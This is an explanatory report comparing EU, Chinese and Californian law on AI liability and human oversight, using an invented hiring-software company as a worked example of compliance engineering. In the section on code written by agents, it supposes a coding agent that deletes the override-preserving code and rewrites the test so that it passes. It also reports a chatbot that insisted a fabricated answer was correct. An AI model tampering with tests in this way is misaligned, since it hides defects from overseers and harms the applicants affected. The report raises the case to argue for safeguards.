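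Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by proving that the defect appeared after they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect came from something they still controlled, such as an update, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of the dosing software is therefore liable if the confusion began with version 3.2, two years after the hospital bought it. The supplier of a defective component, such as a language model, can also be liable.

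Patients rarely have the logs or test results that would prove a defect. Once a patient has made the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when the patient shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

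Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, its design duty can also support claims for compensation. A patient who can show that dosing software had no working override, and that an override would have prevented the injury, has a good argument that the software was defective. The manufacturer would then have to disprove the defect.

The directive does not help people who sue the organisation that used the software. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that autumn. Claims against a careless deployer therefore depend on national law, which varies between countries.

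Member states have until 9 December to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill to do so in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, patients will have to rely on existing law, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible. A developer that sells across the EU therefore needs to check each country's law.

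### China's 24 articles on AI disputes

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion, effective immediately, on how judges should apply existing laws to AI disputes. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* notes that the opinion is a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. It still has considerable practical authority because lower courts look to it for guidance.

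Under Article 3, a person harmed by AI must normally prove that somebody was at fault. Judges consider the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the possible harm, and what the developer or provider did to prevent it. They also consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm. Human oversight therefore matters when judging either side's fault. For example, a stop button can show that the developer took precautions and that the user had a chance to intervene.

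The default does not apply where a statute sets another standard. China's personal information law, for example, makes an organisation that mishandles personal data liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. If the supermarket chain's screener harmed Elena through unlawful data processing in China, the chain would have to prove that it was not at fault to avoid liability.

Defective products are another exception. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, writes in *Legal Daily* that the opinion applies product liability to AI with a physical form, such as self-driving cars. Judges deciding whether such a product is defective consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. Generative AI that only produces information normally falls under the fault standard, even in medicine and finance, where its provider must take more care. The same dosing advice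 might therefore fall under product liability if it came from an infusion pump, but under the fault standard if it came from a chatbot.

Users may also struggle to prove their claims, because the company holds the logs. Sun writes that if a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic data, the court can presume that the other side's claim about the data is true. This resembles the EU's presumption.

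Article 7 deals with generated content that damages somebody's reputation or privacy. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a lawyer has been in prison. The lawyer can send the provider proof of identity and preliminary evidence, such as a screenshot. The lawyer doesn't need to supply a web address, since the false statement may exist only in new answers. A provider that does not promptly stop the model from repeating the statement is liable for the harm. A user who deliberately provokes the false statement is liable too.

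A court official justified this rule by saying that providers cannot review every answer or foresee what users will type, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). But the first hundred people may read the falsehood before the lawyer hears of it. Judges may still hold a provider liable without notice if it ignored an obvious violation, according to an account of the drafting in *People's Court Daily*. The opinion has no separate article on this, so it is hard to predict what will count as obvious.

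A regional court in Munich took a stricter view of Google's AI summaries, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. It issued a temporary injunction and held Google directly responsible for the false claims, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

### Driver assistance and open-source code

The opinion's rule on driver assistance covers accidents caused by both a defective car and a careless driver. The victim can sue both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares, as the legal scholar Shen Weixing explains in state broadcaster 央视新闻's report *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). If the damage is one million yuan and the court finds the manufacturer 60% responsible, the manufacturer pays 600,000 and the driver 400,000. If the driver has no money or insurance,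 the victim does not receive that 400,000. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer would owe the victim the whole million.

Courts can order manufacturers to produce complete records of what the driver-assistance system did. According to another report by the broadcaster, consumers can also sue a manufacturer that exaggerated a car's abilities, for example by advertising driver assistance as "self-driving". Such advertising can weaken oversight because drivers who believe it have less reason to watch the road.

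*Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a court in Taizhou found no defect in a car whose emergency braking could not detect certain objects, because the manufacturer had clearly disclosed this in the manual. This approach favours manufacturers more than the EU directive does, since few drivers remember a list of undetectable objects when they encounter one.

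A court may find people who contribute free open-source code not liable if they have publicly explained what the code does and its security risks, according to the summary in *People's Court Daily*. Shen's reason is that they earn nothing from the code and cannot control what others do with it. However, the rule is in the opinion's part on intellectual property, so it is uncertain whether it would protect a volunteer whose code contributed to a physical injury.

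### What care was enough in Hangzhou

The best-known Chinese judgment on AI errors came shortly before the opinion and followed the same approach. In June 2025, a man asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it replied that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

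The man lost, and neither side appealed. The lawyer Ivy Liang dates the judgment to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025, citing the court's announcement of 29 December. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because a chatbot cannot make legal commitments on its own and the company had not used it to make one. The court also classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the man had to prove that the company was at fault.

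The court then examined three duties of care:

- Illegal or harmful content calls for strict review, but the law does not require every answer to be accurate. The court considered it technically infeasible to check them all.
- The provider must make users aware of the chatbot's limits. This one had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently on the screen.
- The provider must use the industry's usual methods to make answers reliable. This one had completed the required security filing and proved that it had several layers of safeguards.

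The company did not need a person to check answers before users saw them. Developers may not be able to rely on this for other products, because the court expected more of services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. The man had also suffered no real harm, because the false answer did not affect his later decisions, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.

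Warnings also do little to protect people who never used the chatbot. In June 2026, MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reported that a court had held a provider liable for false information from its AI that damaged a person's reputation. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes what may be the same dispute, in which a court ordered Baidu to apologise because its AI had generated a false claim that a lawyer had a criminal conviction.

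An American judge reached a result closer to Hangzhou's. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the human check worked and the journalist did not publish it. The judge dismissed Walters' claim after finding no negligence or actual malice by OpenAI, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

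### Workday and California's AB 316

U.S. law on compensation for harm comes mostly from the states and their courts, and judges still disagree about when software counts as a product under liability law. For hiring tools, the most important case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California based on anti-discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

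Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. The seller of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet does not take part in the decision. In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join.

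Both rulings let the case go ahead without deciding whether Workday's tools discriminated, and the collective action rests on a preliminary certification that the court can reverse. Even so, the agency theory is a serious risk for vendors. The more of the employer's decision a tool takes over, the more easily an applicant can sue its maker. A recruiter weakens the theory by truly reviewing each application, but clicking "reject" after eight seconds gives the vendor little help.

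California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an AI travel agent spends a customer's money on the wrong flights, for example, its developer can't defend itself by saying that the program acted on its own. The developer is not automatically liable, however. It can still argue that it could not foresee the harm, that something else caused it, or that the customer was partly at fault, which could include failing to oversee the program properly.

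### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article on accidents with automated systems, the American anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame despite having had little control and so protecting the technology and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they did not understand.

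Chinese drivers have made a similar complaint. *National Business Daily* reports that driver assistance has sometimes switched itself off a second before a collision, leaving the driver formally in control. Under the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases of February 2026, drivers remain fully responsible for driving safely when assistance is on, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). Those cases concern criminal liability, and under the September opinion a manufacturer may still have to pay for a defect.

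After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, blame and payment also fell on different parties. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which reached a settlement with the victim's family, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some blame. But Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking during automated driving and relied on one bored person to make up for the software's mistakes.

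### One overdose under three systems

Suppose an update makes a hospital's dosing software read a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms. The software recommends more than twice the right dose of a blood thinner. A doctor with a long queue approves the dose after 20 seconds, and the patient has a stroke. The damage is €400,000, with €300,000 for medical costs and lost income and €100,000 for pain. A court considers the software company 70% responsible and the doctor 30%.

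In the EU, the company owes the patient the full €400,000 if the new directive applies. The doctor's mistake does not reduce that sum, because the directive does not let a manufacturer deduct a third party's share. The patient may instead sue the hospital under national law. If the company pays, it can try to recover the doctor's share, €120,000, from the hospital.

In China, liability depends largely on whether the software legally counts as a product. If it is a medical device, the patient can claim compensation for a defect from either the maker or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the maker. If it is only an information service, the patient must prove that the company was at fault. The company would then pay €280,000 and the hospital €120,000 under the approach the court uses for driver assistance.

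In California, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses, so the patient can collect the full €300,000 from either side, but each defendant owes only its own share of the €100,000 in damages for pain. With 70% of the fault, the company could owe up to €370,000. The doctor's side could owe up to €330,000, but the patient can't collect more than €400,000 in total. The company can't use the software's autonomy as a defense, but it will surely argue that the doctor was at fault. It may also argue that software is not a product, or that it had to warn only the doctor, not the patient.

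None of the three systems makes the doctor's approval a complete defence for the company. That counts against a simple version of Elish's claim, at least financially. In Europe and China, the hospital will usually pay the doctor's share of the damages. California limits hospitals' ability to employ doctors, so the doctor may be sued personally, although malpractice insurance would normally pay. But insurance does not protect a doctor from disciplinary proceedings or bad publicity, which are closer to what Elish was describing.

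Whether oversight duties shift liability from an AI system's developer to its user depends on how courts treat control. If a judge asks only whether a doctor could have rejected the system's advice, an override button moves some responsibility to the doctor. Article 26 of the AI Act could also shift liability to the hospital, because a patient's lawyer can cite a breach of it as evidence of the hospital's negligence. The button protects the developer much less if the judge also asks whether the doctor had the time and information to notice the error. The experiments on overseers described earlier would then be useful evidence, because they show how often competent people accept wrong advice.

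Contracts can shift the cost again. Under the EU directive, the software company, as manufacturer, cannot exclude its liability to the patient, but its contract may require the hospital to reimburse it for any claim that follows a doctor's approval. The company then benefits from adding approval steps that don't work. A hospital with enough bargaining power should refuse such a clause, or limit it to cases where the doctor ignored a clear and specific warning.

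## What changes in the work of software teams

When a hospital and its software supplier dispute who should pay for an overdose, much of the evidence comes from the supplier's logs, tests and manuals, which engineers have to prepare before anything goes wrong. Perrin, an invented company in Leipzig with 60 staff, sells hiring software that ranks applicants and includes an agent that books interviews. Its customers include a supermarket chain in Germany, a hotel group in Colorado and a car-parts maker in Shanghai.

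Perrin's software resembles the system described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions for developers that researchers wrote with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The software uses a language model that Perrin rents to extract facts from CVs and job descriptions. It then converts those facts into a form it can compare, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

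German and Chinese data protection law already applies to this product. Colorado's ADMT Act will apply from 1 January 2027, and the EU's high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. According to Crenshaw, Colorado's attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but that statement isn't binding. Perrin redesigns its ranking about twice a year, so it can't count on the EU's exemption for older systems either.

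### From duties to components

Perrin gives each duty to one named employee. The laws leave this division of work to the company.

| Requirement | Software component | Evidence kept | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters can understand and question a score (EU) | Review screen that shows the score only after a first opinion | User tests | Design lead |
| Applicants can learn why they were rejected (all three markets) | Recorded reasons, saved with the score | Points for each criterion, model version | Scoring engineer |
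| A person can change the result (EU, Colorado) | Override that also updates e-mails and the personnel system | Tests that the change survives a recalculation | Back-end lead |
| The system can halt safely (EU) | Stop switch for scoring and booking | Results of quarterly drills | Operations lead |
| The agent stays within its user's authority (Chinese policy) | Permission limits outside the language model | Permissions granted, actions refused | Agent team lead |
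| The system records events (EU) | Event log | Monthly check for gaps | Data engineer |
| Records last long enough (EU, Colorado, China) | Retention settings for each market | Deletion reports | Privacy officer |
| Customers know the tool's limits (EU, Colorado) | Customer documentation for each version | Copies sent, with dates | Product manager |
| Updates do not undo compliance (EU, Colorado) | Release gate | Test results, signed decision | Head of quality |
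| Serious failures reach customers and authorities (all three markets) | Incident form and on-call rota | Timeline of each incident | Operations lead |

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also matches legal requirements with technical checks, including one that confirms a person can take control at any time during operation. Perrin's engineers can run that check in an afternoon, but it doesn't test whether a tired recruiter notices a bad score.

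The booking agent, like the ranking, can affect who gets an interview. *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that the state's new law excludes certain administrative uses, and the bill that the Colorado General Assembly first considered named routine scheduling among them. But suppose the hotel group has 20 interview slots and a recruiter has approved 30 applicants. If the agent offers the slots in order of rank, the ranking determines who gets an interview. The agent also screens out applicants if it closes the file of anyone who doesn't answer within 48 hours.

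Perrin therefore lets the agent offer times, send confirmations and move appointments, but only for applicants whom a recruiter has selected. When the slots run out or an applicant doesn't reply, the agent has to ask the recruiter. It has no technical means of rejecting anyone. If an employee presses stop, the agent finishes or cancels the booking in progress and lists every open invitation. Recruiters can carry on with an unranked list.

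### Reasons that come from the score

Perrin uses the language model only to find facts, and a simple formula awards the points. If the model chose the score itself, its explanation of the score might be wrong, as in the earlier example of the employment gap. An applicant for a warehouse job gets 40 out of 40 for experience, 22 out of 30 for availability and 0 out of 30 for a forklift licence, which makes 62. The screen shows that the software found no licence. The recruiter opens the CV, sees the licence on page two and corrects the score to 92.

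Punzi and colleagues note that older keyword-based methods are comparatively transparent but capture little meaning, while most newer systems use representations that are harder to audit. The points formula in this design may likewise overlook someone who ran a market stall for ten years and would make an excellent warehouse manager. Perrin can let the model point out such experience in a note that doesn't affect the score, although the note may still influence the recruiter.

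Colorado gives Perrin a commercial reason to accept the loss. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law required rejection notices to give specific reasons, not just refer to "internal standards". If a score was among the main reasons, the notice had to disclose it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool if its vendor couldn't supply the main reasons for an individual result. The state has since revised the draft.

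The same draft would require Perrin to collect its suppliers' documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on to customers. A supplier that the Act exempts as a general-purpose provider may have none to give, and Perrin's own tests would then be the hotel group's main source of information.

### What goes into the log

For the log, whose contents the AI Act leaves largely open, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests identifying the exact datasets behind each model and watching for drift, a gradual change in the data or the results. Both help engineers find a fault. Perrin also needs to show what the recruiter did, so an entry looks like this:

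| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time and case number | 9 March 2027, 10:42:17; A-20817 |
| Versions | Software 4.3.1; model of 12 February; instructions 88 |
| Input | Fingerprint of the CV file; facts extracted |
| Output | Score 62; rank 31 of 140 |
| Reasons | Experience 40/40; availability 22/30; licence 0/30 |
| Reviewer | R-07 |
| First opinion, before seeing the score | Interview |
| Documents opened | CV, 140 seconds; certificates, 35 seconds |
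| Final decision and reason | Interview; licence on page two |
| Agent action and permission | Invitation sent; permission P-12, expires 30 April |

Teams can easily misread the Act's logging requirements. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, lists a reference database among the minimum log contents for high-risk systems in general, but the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires this only for remote biometric identification. A team that followed the guide for a hiring tool would log a database the tool may not have, and could leave out the tool's score.

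Minimum retention periods differ between markets. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months. In Colorado, both developers and deployers must keep their compliance records for at least three years, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The hotel group needs the reviewer fields for that whole period because they are its best evidence that somebody independently read the CV. But a German employer would struggle to justify keeping every rejected applicant's CV for three years under the GDPR. Perrin therefore stores CVs separately from decision records and sets a deletion date for each market.

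### Three measures and one month of reviews

In March, recruiters at the German supermarket chain review 1,200 recommendations in 80 hours. Perrin has planted errors in 60 of them, using invented applicants whom the agent can't contact. The recruiters change 96 of the 1,140 genuine recommendations and catch 39 of the planted errors.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 96 ÷ 1,140 | 8.4% |
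| Time per review | 80 hours ÷ 1,200 | 4 minutes |
| Planted errors caught | 39 ÷ 60 | 65% |

Nobody knows how many of the 96 changes were right. Reviews averaged four minutes, but Perrin sees from the individual times that half took 30 seconds each and the other half took seven and a half minutes each. Recruiters caught 12 of the 30 planted errors in the quick reviews (40%) and 27 of the 30 in the slow ones (90%).

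If the software is wrong about 5% of genuine applicants, it made 57 errors in March. At a catch rate of 65%, recruiters will miss about 20 of them, assuming that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. With only 60 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 52% and 76%, so Perrin should not treat a rise to 70% in April as proof of improvement. The gap between quick and slow reviews is large enough to act on. The chain could give recruiters smaller batches and then repeat the test.

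More measurement can also make the job worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops about oversight screens, warns that long periods of monitoring can be monotonous, stressful and far removed from people's expertise. Recruiters who know that the software times each review may leave a CV open while doing something else, so the recorded time overstates the review. In Germany, the works council, which represents staff, must agree before an employer introduces software that can monitor employees' performance. Perrin therefore shows German customers team totals by default.

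### The release gate and the incident route

Before each update, Perrin runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 test applications. If a new version from the model supplier moves 40 applicants across the shortlist cut-off in either direction, the head of quality has to find out why, repeat the tests for different groups of applicants and decide whether the update can go out. Cosmetic changes, such as a new button colour, can skip most of these steps.

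The gate also triggers legal work. Colorado requires developers to tell customers about material updates. The bill as introduced treated an update as material if the developer should know that it is likely to materially affect the tool's results. An update that changes 40 outcomes in 1,000 would probably qualify. In the EU, Perrin has to check whether the update is a substantial modification.

Some failures will get through the gate. Suppose the agent sends 300 applicants in Denver the wrong interview date at two in the morning. The on-call engineer stops the agent, preserves the logs, lists the affected applicants and alerts the hotel group before its office opens. An operations manager and a lawyer then decide whether they must report the incident to any authority. Reporting deadlines range from 24 hours for some security problems to 15 days for most serious incidents with high-risk systems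 in the EU. Perrin follows the same process for every incident and makes the first decision within a day, so that nobody has to look up the deadline at night.

### What Perrin can build once

Perrin can use the same review screen, override, stop switch, log format, release gate and permission system everywhere. According to Geopolitechs, an office agent in China will probably need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection, logs and company controls. German and American customers would want these too.

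| Must differ | Germany | Colorado | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and servers | American model, servers in the EU | American model, servers in the US | Chinese model, servers in China |
| Information after a rejection | Mostly on request | Notice within 30 days | On request |
| Applicant's way to challenge it | Human intervention | Human review, if commercially reasonable | Right to refuse a solely automated decision |
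| Default period for decision records | Six months | Three years | Three years |
| Figures on individual recruiters | Only if the works council agrees | Customer decides | Customer decides, after informing staff |

The Shanghai version costs the most to maintain. The leading American suppliers don't offer their models in mainland China, and Chinese law sets conditions for sending personal data abroad, so Perrin runs a separate copy with a Chinese model. Because that model will make different mistakes, test results from Germany are of little use to the Shanghai customer, and this version needs its own tests and manual.

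Following the strictest rule everywhere would be simpler, and it works for the recorded reasons, which benefit German applicants as well. Retention periods have to differ, because Colorado requires some records to be kept for at least three years, which is probably too long for CVs in Germany. Contracts have to differ too. According to Goodwin, Colorado divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer by fault and voids clauses that make one reimburse the other. Perrin's standard clause, under which customers pay for any claim, would be void there.

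### How companies interpret the duties

Most of the evidence on real companies comes from small studies. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 practitioners, mostly from larger organisations. Almost all the practitioners considered the AI Act important, but only one reported that internal requirements were fully implemented and monitored. Six relied on documented checklists, tables or wikis, and none had automated the collection of evidence. One participant's main difficulty was finding the capacity for this work under daily delivery pressure.

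The five respondents who worked on high-risk systems reported less readiness than the others, scoring 40 out of 100 against 60. They may have understood better how much was missing, but five people are too few to support a firmer conclusion. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and were exploring demand for an AI compliance tool they hoped to design. One researcher works for T-Systems, an IT services company that could profit from such demand.

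When Punzi and colleagues worked through the duties with the bank, they found that information from model suppliers was missing, a problem application builders complain about. Even with a perfect checklist, Perrin may be unable to fill in the line about the model's training data.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools that assess a system from questionnaires, uploaded documents or a chat. These tools appeal to small companies and individual developers, who often lack legal expertise. Such a tool may correctly classify Perrin's product as high-risk, but it can't detect from a questionnaire that recruiters miss a third of the planted errors.

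### What compliance costs

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the first draft of the AI Act contains the best-known official estimate of compliance costs. It estimated the extra work each requirement would add for a typical high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for the conformity assessment. The system's user would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

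These figures leave out the cost of a new quality management system. The study behind the assessment, led by the think tank CEPS, put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with links to the technology industry, used such numbers to warn that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000. The CEPS researchers replied that the high figure applied only to companies that had to build a quality system from scratch. Perrin might be one of them.

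All these estimates predate the final Act and the spread of language models. The oversight figure looks especially low. The supermarket chain's 80 hours of reviews a month would cost €38,400 a year at €40 an hour, although its recruiters would have spent some of that time reading CVs anyway. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 47% of respondents spent less than ten hours a month mapping and checking legal requirements. Ten hours a month at €60 an hour would cost €7,200 a year, but the survey predates the high-risk duties, and some respondents expected the work to grow by half or more.

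Consultants and vendors of compliance software publish estimates too. They profit when compliance looks expensive and their own product looks cheap, so a company should ask for the hours behind any such figure. Perrin's own budget, also invented, assumes that one week of an employee's time costs €2,000:

| Work | Weeks | Would a careful team do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Log, permission limits, release gate, incident drills | 24 | Mostly |
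| Review screen, recorded reasons, override, safe stop | 22 | Mostly, for a tool that affects people's jobs |
| Quality system, technical file, conformity assessment | 36 | Only in part |
| Notices, settings and manuals for each market | 14 | No |
| Total | 96 | |

The total is €192,000 before lawyers' fees. The last two kinds of work account for €100,000 of it.

### What the law asks of an individual engineer

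The AI Act's duties and fines fall on the company that sells the system under its name, so an engineer at Perrin doesn't become a provider by writing the ranking code. Colorado law also places its duties and fines on the business. An engineer who notices that overrides disappear overnight should report it because the job requires it, and the company then has to act. EU law prohibits retaliation against employees who report breaches of the AI Act.

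A provider can be a "natural or legal person", so a freelancer who sells a CV screener under her own name has all the provider's duties. If she writes the same code for Perrin under contract, Perrin is the provider, and she owes it only what the contract and general law require.

China's personal information law goes further and allows fines for the people directly responsible for a violation. The fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and can reach one million yuan (about $140,000) in serious cases. An engineer who knowingly switched off the deletion of applicants' data could be fined, although a Chinese authority would find it hard to collect from somebody in Leipzig. A project leader in China may also have to sign the ethics promise described earlier.

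Under the European Union's amending regulation, officials of the AI Office can ask staff, including engineers, for explanations during an inspection and record the answers. That power covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises, and a company like Perrin, which rents its model, will normally deal with a national authority. The record of a release decision should still be clear enough for an engineer to explain the decision two years later.

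### Code that no person wrote

Perrin's engineers now leave much of their programming to AI agents. Suppose an agent rewrites the overnight recalculation of scores and deletes the line of code that preserves recruiters' overrides. It also rewrites the test, so the test passes. The next morning, 70 applicants whom recruiters had accepted are back on the rejection list.

Perrin is just as responsible as if an employee had made the mistake. It remains the provider under the AI Act whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code. Liability under product liability law similarly depends on whether the software was defective. Perrin could try to recover its losses from the coding agent's supplier, but the contract would probably severely limit how much it could recover.

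The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, takes the same approach to manufacturers. It covers the phone app that Perrin gives recruiters and the servers the app needs to work. It generally doesn't cover software that customers use only through a web browser. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, Perrin will have to assess security risks, list the app's software components, check those from third parties, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

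These duties are well suited to AI-written code. If an agent adds an abandoned open-source library to the app, Perrin must know that the library is there and replace it if it is unsafe. Complying also saves work, because under the Digital Omnibus a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions is treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

Neither law requires a person to read every line of code. A coding agent isn't a high-risk system merely because it helps to build one, so Article 14 doesn't apply to Perrin's use of it. The AI Act does require the technical file to describe how the provider used other companies' tools in development, and those tools arguably include coding agents.

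Engineers would soon be unable to read all the code that AI agents write. If the agents change 12,000 lines a week and an engineer can check 300 lines an hour, reviewing a week's changes takes 40 hours. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, describes a shift from inspecting finished code towards judging its architecture, whether it fits its context and whether people can maintain it. The paper also cites research in which developers trusted plausible AI suggestions too readily, particularly on security.

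Perrin therefore reads some code closely and tests the rest. An engineer has to approve any change to the override, the stop switch, the permission limits or the log. People base the acceptance tests for these parts on the legal requirements, and the coding agents can't edit the tests. One test changes a score, runs the overnight job and checks that the change is still there. It would have caught the mistake with the 70 applicants.

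### A burden or ordinary good engineering?

Small companies complain mainly about fixed costs. The 96 weeks of work are 3.6% of the working time of Perrin's 60 employees, assuming each works 44 weeks a year. For a company with six employees and the same product, they would be 36%. According to the study of compliance checkers, the burden is especially significant for small firms and individual developers. Lai and colleagues cite a study of 23 organisations in which tight deadlines, high costs and overlapping rules were major obstacles, particularly for start-ups and smaller companies.

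Defenders of the duties reply that any serious team keeps logs, tests updates and can switch its product off, and that a hiring tool without these safeguards would be a poor product even if no law existed. Nearly half of Perrin's budget supports this view. Large customers will also ask for evidence of these safeguards, whatever the supplier's size, because they have their own duties.

The argument is much weaker for the other half of the budget. A good engineer can build a working override without three sets of notices or a conformity file. These documents mostly help outsiders who can't see the code, such as inspectors and rejected applicants. That is a legitimate reason to require them despite their cost.

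The Digital Omnibus reduces this part of the cost by simplifying the paperwork for smaller companies. It leaves the required level of protection unchanged. This is right because an applicant wrongly rejected by a six-person company's software is no better off than one wrongly rejected by Perrin's. The six-person company would gain more from finished standards, a ready-made form and model contracts than from weaker oversight duties. It needs this help well before December 2027, while its design is still easy to change.
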